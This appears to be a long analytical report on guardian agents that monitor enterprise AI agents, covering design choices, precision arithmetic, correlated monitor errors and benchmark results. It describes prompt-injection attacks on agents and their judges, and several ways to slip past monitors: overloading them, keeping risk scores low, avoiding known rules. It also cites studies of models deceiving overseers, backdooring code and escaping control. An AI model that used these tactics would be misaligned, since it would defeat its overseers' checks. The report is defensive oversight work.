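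Restricting what an agent can do is more useful than only being able to run or stop it. If the alarm is false, an expense agent can still do part of its job while someone investigates. But the restriction comes after a suspicious attempt, so the company still needs a control that stops the first harmful action.

The guardians investigate why the risk changed and recommend or apply restrictions. *Microsoft、AIエージェントの危険な操作を別のAIが監視・制御* (2026), from the Japanese news site Mynavi News, explains that people still set the security policies and approval conditions. Microsoft argues that security staff can't examine every alert when a company has thousands of agents. Help Net Security's account gives no figures for recall, false alarms or delay, so it doesn't show how well the guardians work.

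### Should the guardian be independent of the platform?

Gartner argues that companies need guardians independent of any one agent platform. Large platforms are adding their own guardians, but according to the notes on Gartner's guide, each works only within its provider's cloud. If an agent in Microsoft's cloud asks an agent in Amazon's to issue a refund, neither provider can supervise the whole exchange alone. An independent guardian could apply the same policy to both agents and keep one record of the exchange.

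Independence also reduces conflicts of interest. A platform provider may not want its guardian to report that the provider's agents are unreliable, or to interrupt them so often that customers leave. Gartner expects independent guardians to eventually overtake built-in ones in capability and market share.

The strongest argument for Microsoft's approach is that a guardian has to be connected to the controls it uses. Microsoft already manages many companies' accounts, devices and documents, so it can remove a permission directly instead of relying on another vendor's product. Project Perception also shares a registry with Agent 365, so a security team doesn't have to match two lists of agents. An independent guardian may have a broader view, but it can block an action only where the platform provides a way to do so.

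Microsoft also wants its guardians to work beyond its own platform. Its security products can now detect 60 types of local agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. That weakens Gartner's objection, although a product that detects an agent on a laptop can't necessarily inspect everything the agent does in another company's cloud.

The two sides also mean different things by independence. Microsoft argues for independence from the model. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued in an essay on 10 October that companies should treat AI models as possible insider threats. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) quotes his central principle: "We need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it." A Microsoft guardian that watches Claude Code meets this standard, since Anthropic doesn't control it. A Microsoft guardian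 that watches a Microsoft agent is less independent of the agent it supervises.

Both positions serve their promoters' commercial interests. Orchid and many other security vendors sell products that could serve as the independent layer. Under30CEO's *AI Agent Security* (2026) relays a TechCrunch writer's criticism that Microsoft's approach is self-serving, because Microsoft invests in OpenAI and Anthropic, builds its own models, and wants customers to buy its security tools instead of the AI developers'. Gartner doesn't reject platform vendors. Microsoft reports being named a Leader in Gartner's first Magic Quadrant (a vendor ranking) for AI agent management platforms.

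The built-in guardian is probably the better starting point for a company whose agents all run on one platform, because it has more context and can act sooner. A company that uses several platforms needs some supervision across them. In either case, someone other than the platform provider should test the guardian, because a provider that reports results for its own guardian has an incentive to overstate them.

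### Should a fixed rule or a model have the final say?

Most companies that have published advice on this want fixed controls to set the limits. In Microsoft's October announcement, which TechRadar quotes, vice president Nadim Abdo wrote: "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." In its guidance, OpenAI calls for permission and policy controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned (pursuing goals its users didn't intend).

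The main argument for fixed rules is that an attacker can't change their verdicts with persuasive text. A hidden instruction in an invoice might lead the agent to accept a new bank account as genuine, and a model judge that reads the same invoice could make the same mistake. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* says that guessing an agent's intent can help assess risk, but warns that an attacker can influence the guess through the text the agent reads. Cloudflare therefore wants enforcement at the tool call and in the network.

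Instructions in the agent's system prompt are an even weaker safeguard. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises advice from specialists at Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, to filter data by the user's permissions before it reaches the model. An attacker can't persuade the agent to reveal a payroll record that it never received.

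Some experimental evidence supports fixed rules. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang describes telling five advanced models to cheat and then adding a single fixed policy at the tool call. Successful cheating fell by roughly 79%. Dang works for a security vendor, and the experiment compared the policy with no policy, not with a model judge. The single rule also failed to stop about a fifth of the cheating.

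The case for using a model's judgement is that many harmful actions don't break any simple rule. If Gartner is right that most unauthorised transactions will come from policy breaches such as oversharing, a guardian has to understand what the information is and why the recipient wants it. A rule strict enough to prevent every inappropriate disclosure would also block a lot of legitimate work, and staff would then ask for exceptions or build agents where the rule doesn't apply.

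Companies can combine rules with a model judge that can add restrictions but never remove them. The judge could hold the 4,200-euro payment because the email looks suspicious, but it couldn't approve a 40,000-euro payment that the rules forbid. An attacker who fooled the judge could therefore only get actions approved that the rules already allow.

Those permitted actions can still do damage, and for them the judge's approval is effectively final. Suppose fixed rules let the invoice agent pay up to 5,000 euros at a time and 20,000 euros a day without a person's approval. If an attacker fools the judge all day, the company could lose 20,000 euros, the most the rules allow. An unreliable judge makes that loss more likely, so a company that has one should set lower limits.

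A fixed rule can also depend on an uncertain assessment. For example, Microsoft's system can block changes when an agent's risk is high, but the risk level depends partly on whether the agent seems to be drifting from its purpose. If a model makes that assessment, an attacker can avoid triggering the rule by keeping the risk level low. Limits on permissions, payment amounts and network destinations don't have this weakness if they apply at every risk level.

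In Business Today's *Satya Nadella flags 'black box' AI risks*, Nadella warns that relying on one AI system to check another can create "nested black boxes", where nobody can inspect the model that does the work or the model that monitors it. He recommends using different models for important checks, since they may make different mistakes, and keeping independent controls.

### Who governs the guardian?

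A guardian that can stop other agents can also do harm. For example, one bad update could make it halt all 300 of a company's agents at the end of the quarter. The notes on Gartner's guide list five kinds of control for guardians: limited access, filters on what they read and write, limits on their actions, continuous monitoring and secure logs.

Limited access follows the principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its job requires. The invoice agent's guardian has to read traces and hold payments, but it doesn't need to create payments or edit bank details. It should also have its own account and its own entry in the catalogue, so the company can tell its actions from those of the agents it watches. Only a person should be able to relax the limits on an agent, because an attacker who fooled the guardian could otherwise use it to gain more access.

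Filtering matters because the guardian reads the same untrusted emails and attachments as the agent. The company could show the judge only the payment request and the supplier's record, without the attachment. That would make hidden instructions less dangerous, but the judge would lose evidence that might reveal the fraud.

The limits Gartner suggests for a guardian's actions include lists of approved functions, caps on how often it can use them, trial runs and a way to undo its decisions. For example, a company might let the guardian pause up to five agents an hour without a person's approval. The cap would limit the damage a faulty guardian could do, but it would also slow down a working one if an attacker took over 50 agents at once.

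The company must also decide what happens if the guardian crashes or takes too long. If actions go ahead without a verdict, an attacker could try to overload the guardian to get actions through unchecked. If they wait, a failure stops all the work. Payments can usually wait a few hours, so the invoice agent should stop, but an agent that sends urgent safety alerts probably shouldn't.

The logs should record each verdict, the evidence behind it and any action the guardian took. According to Financial Express' *'Insider risks'*, Nadella wants "tamper-proof human readable evidence" of every meaningful action. One common method gives each log entry a hash, a short code calculated from that entry and the previous hash. Changing an old entry then changes every later hash. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should keep copies of recent hashes on a system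 that neither the guardian nor its administrators can change. Comparing the log with these copies reveals edits, but not actions that were never logged.

People then have to read some of the logs. If reviewers look only at the actions the guardian flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of its misses, so they should also read a random sample of what it allowed. Gartner's guide recommends tracking how often the guardian intervenes. A sudden fall in interventions might mean the agents have improved or the guardian has stopped receiving their tool calls. The company can tell which by regularly submitting a simulated fraudulent payment in a test account and checking whether the guardian holds it.

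Nadella also wants an authorised person to be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. That control has to work even if the guardian fails, so it shouldn't run through the guardian. UA.News' *Microsoft unveils Guardian Agents to monitor AI agents* describes a platform from the chipmaker Nvidia that isolates agents and can stop them through hardware. A smaller company could get some of the same protection by giving an employee access to disable the invoice agent's service account and having them practise before an emergency.

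## What probability theory says about catching rare problems

A guardian can catch most harmful actions in a test and still be of little use in practice, where nearly all the actions it checks are harmless. Probability theory shows how good a guardian has to be, and how much a second guardian or a risk score could add. The worked examples in this section use invented figures, and most assume that errors are independent, meaning that one error doesn't change the chance of another.

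### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's 5,000 agents each make 200 tool calls a day, and 100 of those million calls are harmful. A guardian with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate would flag 90 of the harmful calls and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision would be about 0.9%, meaning that fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At thirty seconds per alarm, checking them all would take about 84 hours a day, which is more than ten full-time employees could do.

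The general formula uses the base rate (b), the recall (r) and the false alarm rate (f):

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

| False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Better recall barely raises precision. A guardian that caught all 100 harmful actions but kept the 1% false alarm rate would still have a precision of only 1%. These averages hold even if errors aren't independent, as long as recall and the false alarm rate stay the same when harm is rare.

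The calculation follows one in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which is about software that searches computer logs for signs of a break-in. Axelsson imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which affects ten records. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught 70% of the intrusion records and had the same false alarm rate, the share of real alarms would fall only to 58%.

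Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring a detector if even half its alarms were false. He had no experiments on security staff, so he relied on research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his target. He acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption and that some intrusions are harder to detect than others.

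Tests of detectors for AI agents show the same problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes a detector of failed agent runs whose alarms were almost always right, but 87% of the runs in the test had failed. With the same recall (63%) and false alarm rate (10%), 25% of its alarms would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be right if 1% failed.

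Precision also depends on which harmless cases the test includes. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), one detector had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of the runs were attacks. Precision rose to 11.7% when the harmless runs were all ordinary and fell to 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks. A company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work should expect precision closer to the lower figure.

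Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is even more misleading. In the example with a million actions, a guardian that approved everything would be 99.99% accurate, while the guardian with 90% recall would be only 99% accurate. Vendors should instead publish recall and the false alarm rate, and state the base rate behind any precision figure. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict misconduct, reports precision at stated base rates for this reason.

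A guardian with low precision can still be a good investment. If each harmful action costs 1,000 euros and checking an alarm costs 5, the company spends about 50,000 euros a day on checking and prevents up to 90,000 euros of damage. The base rate might also be higher. If counting every instance of oversharing as harmful raises it to 1%, the same guardian has a precision of 48%. But the guardian works only if people keep carefully reading 10,000 mostly false alarms a day, and Axelsson argues that they won't.

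### False alarms over a whole task

A false alarm rate per step understates how often a guardian disrupts work. Suppose a guardian interrupts a task whenever it flags a step, and it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless steps. If its errors are independent, a harmless task with 50 steps has a 78% chance (0.995^50) of finishing without interruption, so the guardian interrupts 22% of such tasks. To interrupt only 1% of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one step in 5,000.

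In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a monitor for tool calls that leak information. If it flagged 5% of calls independently, about 69% of runs would contain at least one flag, but only 59% did. Clustered false alarms interrupt fewer tasks, but they may repeatedly interrupt the same kinds of task, and the staff who depend on those tasks may ask for an exemption.

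A guardian's recall can also be higher over a whole task than at a single step. If an agent needs four harmful steps to steal some data, and the guardian has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it has a 94% chance of catching at least one. But a fraudulent payment may take only one step. Independence is also doubtful, because a model judge that treats a fake email as real at the first step will probably still do so at the fourth.

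### What a second guardian adds

Two guardians that each miss 20% of harmful actions would both miss 4% if their misses were independent (0.2 × 0.2). They would both miss 12% if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means that they miss exactly the same actions. For two guardians with the same miss rate (m) and a correlation of c, the formula is:

share that both miss = m² + c × m × (1 − m)

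The second guardian still helps when the misses correlate at 0.5, but it removes 8 percentage points of misses instead of 16.

The company must also decide whether one alarm is enough to stop an action. The table below uses the earlier example of a million daily actions, 100 of them harmful. Each guardian has 80% recall and a 1% false alarm rate, and the last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 for both misses and false alarms.

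| Arrangement | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| One guardian | 80 caught, 10,000 false alarms | Same |
| Either guardian can stop an action | 96 caught, 19,900 false alarms | 88 caught, 14,900 false alarms |
| Both guardians must agree | 64 caught, 100 false alarms | 72 caught, 5,000 false alarms |

If the two guardians' errors were independent, requiring both to agree would raise precision from 0.8% to 39%, which might justify the extra misses. With correlated errors, precision would reach only 1.4%. Independence therefore matters even more to a company that buys a second guardian to reduce false alarms than to one that buys it to reduce misses.

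### Evidence that errors coincide

Software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on the output. This works best if the programs fail independently. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether they do, using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each student worked alone from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, and each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

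Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests. The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 such tests expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. For example, four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places. Guardians could also miss the same problems, since a subtle fraud is hard for any of them to spot.

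Knight and Leveson warned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They concluded that using several versions might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was pointless. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing some critics of misdescribing the experiment.

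Language models share errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the average was 42%, against about 13% at random.

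Models from the same company or of similar size agreed more on their errors. But accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed, so buying a second guardian from another supplier may not be enough.

The 60% figure is how often the two models gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It doesn't measure how often both were wrong, so it isn't the correlation in the formula above. A guardian that can only allow or block has just one way to miss a harmful action, so the relevant measure is how often two guardians miss the same action.

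Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much models' answers overlap beyond what their accuracy would predict. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge the answers of 39 others without access to the correct answers. After adjusting for differences in accuracy, they found that all nine gave higher marks to models similar to themselves.

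In one example, a large model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%. A guardian built on the same model as the agent it watches may similarly approve a bad payment because it makes the same mistake. The evidence is indirect, though, because multiple-choice questions aren't tool calls. Goel and colleagues also acknowledge that the correlations they found don't establish that similarity causes the higher marks.

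Other studies measure the correlation between judges' errors directly:

- In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), it averaged 0.39 between pairs of judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one, and together they provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent judges.
- *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, reports 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families.
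- *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports averages from 0.13 to 0.28 for different groups of judges. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the training seed (the random starting point for training) didn't eliminate the shared errors.

The illustrative correlation of 0.5 is therefore realistic for two judges from the same family but probably too high for judges from different families. At a correlation of 0.34, two guardians that each miss 20% of problems would both miss about 9%. That is lower than the 12% at 0.5, but more than twice the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

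The most relevant evidence comes from *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026). Yang tested fixed rules and model judges on the same 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which a guardian should block.

| Pair | Missed separately | Both miss if independent | Both missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

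The judges tended to miss the same actions, with a correlation of about 0.43, while the rules' misses were almost independent of the judge's. This is probably because the rules look for patterns in an action's text, while the judges interpret its meaning. The result supports combining rules with a judge instead of adding a second judge.

Yang also found that a guardian's own recall is a poor guide to how much it adds to other checks. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but they caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed.

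The result for rules and judges may be too favourable, because developers had tuned the rules on some of the actions and added rules when others exposed a gap. On a separate set of 189 actions that the rules didn't target, the rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked, and the overlap between their misses and the judges' was about halfway between what independence would produce and complete overlap. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapt. An attacker who knew the rules could avoid them and concentrate on fooling the judge.

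A company can measure the overlap by running both guardians on the same labelled actions and counting the joint misses. With 300 harmful actions and two guardians that each miss 20%, it should expect about 12 joint misses if the misses are independent and 36 if their correlation is 0.5, a difference large enough to detect. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence for software that must almost never fail, so a vendor's claim that two guardians together miss one action in a million deserves scepticism.

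### What a risk score could add

In-depth review may be too expensive for every action. Suppose a company can afford it for a fifth of its traffic, or 200,000 of its million daily actions. If the company chooses these at random, they will include about 20 of the 100 harmful actions, and a guardian with 90% recall will catch about 18. If the company instead uses a risk score to choose the 200,000, and they include 60 of the harmful actions, the same guardian will catch about 54.

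The score also raises precision. With a 1% false alarm rate, both methods produce about 2,000 false alarms, but precision is 2.6% with the score and 0.9% without it. This assumes that the guardian works equally well on high-scoring and low-scoring agents. It could do worse on the high-scoring ones if their tasks are more complicated.

The guardian misses six of the harmful actions it reviews, and another 40 never reach it. Improving recall from 90% to 100% would therefore catch only six more, while a score that put 80 harmful actions in the reviewed group would catch 18 more. A score that put only ten in that group would do worse than random selection, which could happen if attackers learned which agents the company doesn't watch closely.

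The 60% figure is crucial, but none of the agent scores described earlier comes with a measurement of it. A company could estimate it by also reviewing a random sample of low-scoring actions. But a daily sample of 20,000 of those 800,000 actions would contain only about one harmful action, so a reasonable estimate would take months.

Uneven supervision can make a useless score look good, and it may also limit how precise a score can be. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on scores that predict violent crime, argues that unequal surveillance can lower the highest precision possible for any score based on the resulting data. An agent score based on past incidents could have the same problem if the company has watched some agents much more closely than others.

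### From the catalogue to a stopped action

A guardian prevents harm only if several things go right. Suppose the catalogue covers 80% of agents, the guardian sees 70% of those agents' actions, it flags 90% of the harmful actions it sees, and the company stops 90% of those in time. The share of harmful actions that the company stops is:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 45%

If in-depth review also covered only the highest-scoring fifth of traffic, and 60% of the harm was there, the result would fall to 27%.

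The multiplication assumes that the links are independent. In particular, it assumes that unregistered agents cause no more than their share of harm, and that the actions the guardian doesn't see are no more dangerous than the ones it sees. If the 20% of agents missing from the catalogue caused 40% of the harm, the company would stop 34% instead of 45%. Without any assumption about how the failures overlap, we can only conclude from the four percentages that the company would stop between 30% and 70% of the harm. It would stop 30% if no harmful action ran into more than one failure, and 70% if the failures overlapped as much as possible.

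Improving the weakest step usually helps most. Raising recall from 90% to 99% would increase the total from 45% to 50%, while raising the share of actions the guardian sees from 70% to 90% would increase it to 58%. A company with a good guardian may therefore gain more by connecting it to more systems than by replacing it with a better one.

### When the agent is more capable than its guardian

The calculations so far treat recall as fixed, but it may fall as agents become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled this as a contest between a guard and an agent that tries to get past it. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict who will win:

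guard's chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

The gap is the agent's rating in the game minus the guard's. The guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when the gap is 400 points.

A model's skill in such a game may differ from its general ability, so Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against each other and worked out how skill in each role rose with general ability. They measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then predicted how often oversight would succeed if the agent was rated 400 points above its overseer.

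| Game | What the guard has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that a model added to a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI character from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks the most promising, but a judge that guessed would be right 50% of the time. The predicted success rates generally fall further as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, the agent's skill rose faster with general ability than the guard's did, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, and the working ones were no harder to notice.

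These predictions already allow for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a stronger one, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so nesting helps only when guarding is easier than evading. Suppose the agent is 800 points more capable than the trusted model, but a guard has a 600-point advantage over an agent of equal ability. If skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, a single step leaves the guard 200 points behind, with a 24% chance of success. With two steps of 400 points, each guard is 200 points ahead, and if the steps are independent, the chance that both succeed is 58%. Without the 600-point advantage, one step would succeed about 1% of the time and two steps slightly less often.

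The model assumes that the trends in the games continue for stronger AI models and that the agent is trying to defeat its guard. These assumptions may not hold in a company. Engels and colleagues instructed models to deceive, and acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real oversight. An invoice agent that misreads a bank account isn't trying to hide the mistake, and its guardian can compare the account with the supplier's file. The 9.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of a typical guardian's recall. The model is more relevant to an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing.

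*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a method that has statistical guarantees and that a company could apply while an agent is in use. A company can also narrow the capability gap by choosing a guardian as capable as the agent, but each check would then cost more. If the trend that Goel and colleagues found continues, the stronger guardian might also share more of the agent's mistakes.

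## Tests on labelled records of agent behaviour

The calculations above use invented figures for recall and false alarms. Researchers usually measure the real figures on records of agents at work. They label each record safe or unsafe, show the guardian the records without the labels, and compare its verdicts with the labels. This lets them test several guardians on the same records without running an agent or risking damage.

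### What the guardian has to judge

Some tests, such as ATBench, described in *UniGuard* (2026), present a whole trace. It includes the tools the agent could use, its calls, the results and its final behaviour, because the user's request alone may not reveal what later goes wrong. In TS-Bench, one of the sets used in *StepGuard* (2026), the guardian reads only the history up to a proposed tool call and decides whether that call would be risky. This is closer to the job of a guardian that has to stop a payment before it is made.

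PolicyGuardBench, which *UniGuard* also describes, pairs each trace with a written policy, and the task is to judge whether the agent broke it. Written policies suit companies better than a universal definition of harm, since one company may let its invoice agent accept new bank details by email while another forbids it.

If a guardian judges each step separately, researchers have to combine its verdicts into one verdict on the whole trace. *AgentDoG* (2026) and *DreamGuard* (2026) both count a trace as flagged if the guardian flags any part of it. Suppose the invoice agent opens its mailbox at step 2 and pays a fraudster at step 9. A guardian still gets credit for catching the trace if it wrongly flags the opening of the mailbox and approves the payment, or if it flags only step 10, after the money has gone. Recall on whole traces can therefore overstate how often a guardian would flag the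 harmful step in time to stop it.

### Who decides what is harmful

*R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), an early test, uses labels from six of its authors: a PhD candidate, three master's students and two undergraduates. They cross-checked one another's labels and settled on a consensus. Under one of their rules, an agent should ask for confirmation before doing anything risky, even if the user has requested it, and the record is unsafe if the agent goes ahead without asking. A company that lets its staff give such orders would disagree with some of those labels, and would see a guardian that matched them as raising false alarms.

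One person wrote the guardian, the test actions and the labelling rules for *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026). The documentation recommends that outsiders relabel a sample and measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when two labellers always agree. Yang predicts a kappa above 0.7 for the verdicts and above 0.55 for the risk levels.

Two tests of finding where an agent went wrong give better evidence on how much labellers agree. The three experts who labelled failures for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) were unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels and discussed those cases until they agreed. For *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), reviewers checked part of the labelled data and changed about 5% of the entries. Deshpande and colleagues treat this as high agreement, but two people labelling from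 scratch would probably agree less, because reviewers may accept labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

In one of its test sets, *StepGuard* leaves out the controversial and "potentially unsafe" cases and keeps only those labelled clearly safe or unsafe. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but a guardian in a company has to judge the difficult cases too, and it will probably make more mistakes on them.

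Omissions, where an agent fails to do something required, are a larger gap in these tests. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guard models and their tests mostly check whether the agent did something forbidden. Suppose a company requires its invoice agent to tell a supplier whenever it rejects an invoice, and the agent rejects one without doing so. Every action in the trace may be permitted, so a guardian that catches every forbidden action in a test could still miss the omission.

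### False alarms on R-Judge

R-Judge has 569 records, and 53% of them are unsafe. The records are short, averaging 2.6 turns and 206 words. In 414 of them, an attacker has hidden an instruction in something the agent reads. The rest concern accidents. In one, a user leaving home asks an agent to turn off the electrical devices, and it turns off the security cameras too.

Yuan and colleagues tested 11 models in 2024, and only OpenAI's GPT-4o clearly did better than guessing. It caught 85% of the unsafe records but also flagged 48% of the safe ones. The main measure was F1, which combines recall and precision, and GPT-4o scored 74.5%. A guardian that called every record unsafe would be nearly useless, but it would have scored 69%, almost as high as GPT-4o.

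GPT-4o raised false alarms more often in the attack records and missed problems more often in the accident records. It caught 91.5% of the successful attacks but also flagged 58% of the safe records in that group, perhaps because it reacted to the hidden instruction even when the agent had ignored it. It caught only 72% of the accidents and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe records in that group. In one accident it missed, the agent posted a file link on Twitter and gave readers permission to edit the file, when they should only have been able to comment.

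Changing the prompt mostly replaced one kind of error with the other. When Yuan and colleagues added a list of risks to look for, GPT-4o's recall rose to 90%, but false alarms rose to 70%. When they added two worked examples instead, false alarms fell to 33% and recall to 77%. Training a model to recognise harmful content was more promising. Llama Guard 2, a small Meta model trained this way, had 74% recall and 36% false alarms, clearly better on both than a general chat model of the same size. But the original Llama Guard flagged only one of the 300 unsafe records.

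Researchers still use R-Judge, and *StepGuard* lists it among its tests, but GPT-4o is now an old model and its score is mainly of historical interest. Comparing that score with results on newer tests would also be the wrong way to measure progress, because the choice of harmless cases can evidently affect results as much as the choice of guardian. In a 2025 test described below, GPT-4o had a false alarm rate of only about 7%, but it was given the full policy, and the safe traces came from an agent that had followed that policy. For R-Judge, Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose safe records in which something could easily have gone wrong.

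### When the guardian's developers also run the test

ShieldAgent (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) is a guardian that turns policy documents into rules it can check. It uses a language model to extract rules from texts such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook, rewrite the vague ones, and group them by the action they concern. For example, if an agent is about to delete a file, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules on deletion, determines the facts they depend on (such as whether the user has confirmed), and runs code to check each rule.

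Each rule has a weight, because some extracted rules are wrong or unimportant. ShieldAgent uses the weights to compare taking the action with not taking it:

probability of an option = e^(weights of the rules it satisfies) ÷ the sum of that quantity for both options

Suppose deleting the file would break one rule with a weight of 2, and not deleting it would break none. ShieldAgent gives deleting the file a probability of 12% and leaving it alone 88%. It blocks the deletion unless the user has chosen to tolerate a gap of at least 76 points. If the broken rule had a weight of 0.2, the probabilities would be 45% and 55%, and a user who tolerated a gap of 20 points would let the deletion through.

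Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on about 3,000 traces they had made by attacking an agent in six web environments, including a shop and a customer database. Some attacks planted bad examples in the agent's memory, and others hid content in web pages. People reviewed the label on each trace. ShieldAgent gave the right verdict 91% of the time, with 4.8% false alarms. GuardAgent, an earlier guardian, was right 83% of the time, and GPT-4o with the policy in its prompt was right about 75% of the time. Asking GPT-4o about every rule separately gave 82% accuracy but 17% false alarms, because one wrong answer about any rule was enough to flag the trace.

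The 90.1% recall reported in the paper's summary is the share of broken rules that ShieldAgent identified, not the share of harmful traces that it flagged. If each part of the test contained equal numbers of safe and harmful traces, ShieldAgent caught about 87% of the harmful ones, based on its accuracy and false alarm figures. That is a good result, but the same team built the guardian and the test. ShieldAgent also did best on three tests by other researchers, with accuracy from 87 to 94%, but those tests supplied only tasks, so Chen and colleagues again had to produce the traces and collect the policies.

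Accuracy is harder to interpret when a test doesn't report recall. *SafePred* (2026) proposes a guardian that tries to predict the consequences of actions. When it judged each step in a set of web agents' traces, it was 90.6% accurate, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%. Its recall would be about 71% if a fifth of the steps were unsafe and about 86% if half were. Another model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, was only 1.2 points less accurate and had a false alarm rate of 2.5%, so a company worried about interruptions might prefer it.

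AgentTrust reports the two kinds of error separately, but for single actions instead of traces. It undoes common tricks for disguising commands, then checks proposed actions, such as commands and network requests, against 170 fixed rules. It can also send anything the rules don't block to a model judge, DeepSeek-V3. Yang offers the software free under an open-source licence and sells commercial licences, so the guardian's developer again has an interest in the result.

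The larger of AgentTrust's two test sets has 630 actions, of which 344 should be blocked, 188 should be allowed and 98 call for a warning. The rules missed 22 of the actions they should have blocked and raised 4 false alarms. The judge alone missed 6 and raised 6 false alarms. Together they missed 1 and raised 9 false alarms. The judge tended to flag routine work, such as copying files to a test server, because it had no information about what was normal for the company.

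Yang also tested two alternatives. A list of 50 forbidden text patterns raised no false alarms but missed 85% of the dangerous actions. NeMo Guardrails, a framework designed for chatbots, caught every dangerous action but also flagged 98% of the harmless ones.

The paper concludes that AgentTrust beats the alternatives on every measure, but this overstates how well the rules did. On their own, they missed nearly four times as many dangerous actions as the judge. They also had an advantage, because Yang developed them using the smaller test set of 300 actions. Between two early versions, the number of rules rose from 22 to 68 and accuracy on that set rose from 44% to 94%. The 630 actions came later, but when one of them exposed a gap, Yang added a rule and kept the action in the test. The paper acknowledges that the result doesn't show how the rules would do on unfamiliar actions. They could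 do much worse, as the fixed rules in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* did on actions that nobody had tuned them for.

### Finding which agent failed, and where

Once a guardian raises an alarm, someone has to find the cause, which may lie with an agent other than the one the guardian stopped.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models can find the source of a failure. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. For each one, experts named the agent at fault and the *decisive error*, the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If one agent copies a bank account number wrongly and another then sends money to it, the decisive error is the copying mistake. The labelling took the three experts about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure.

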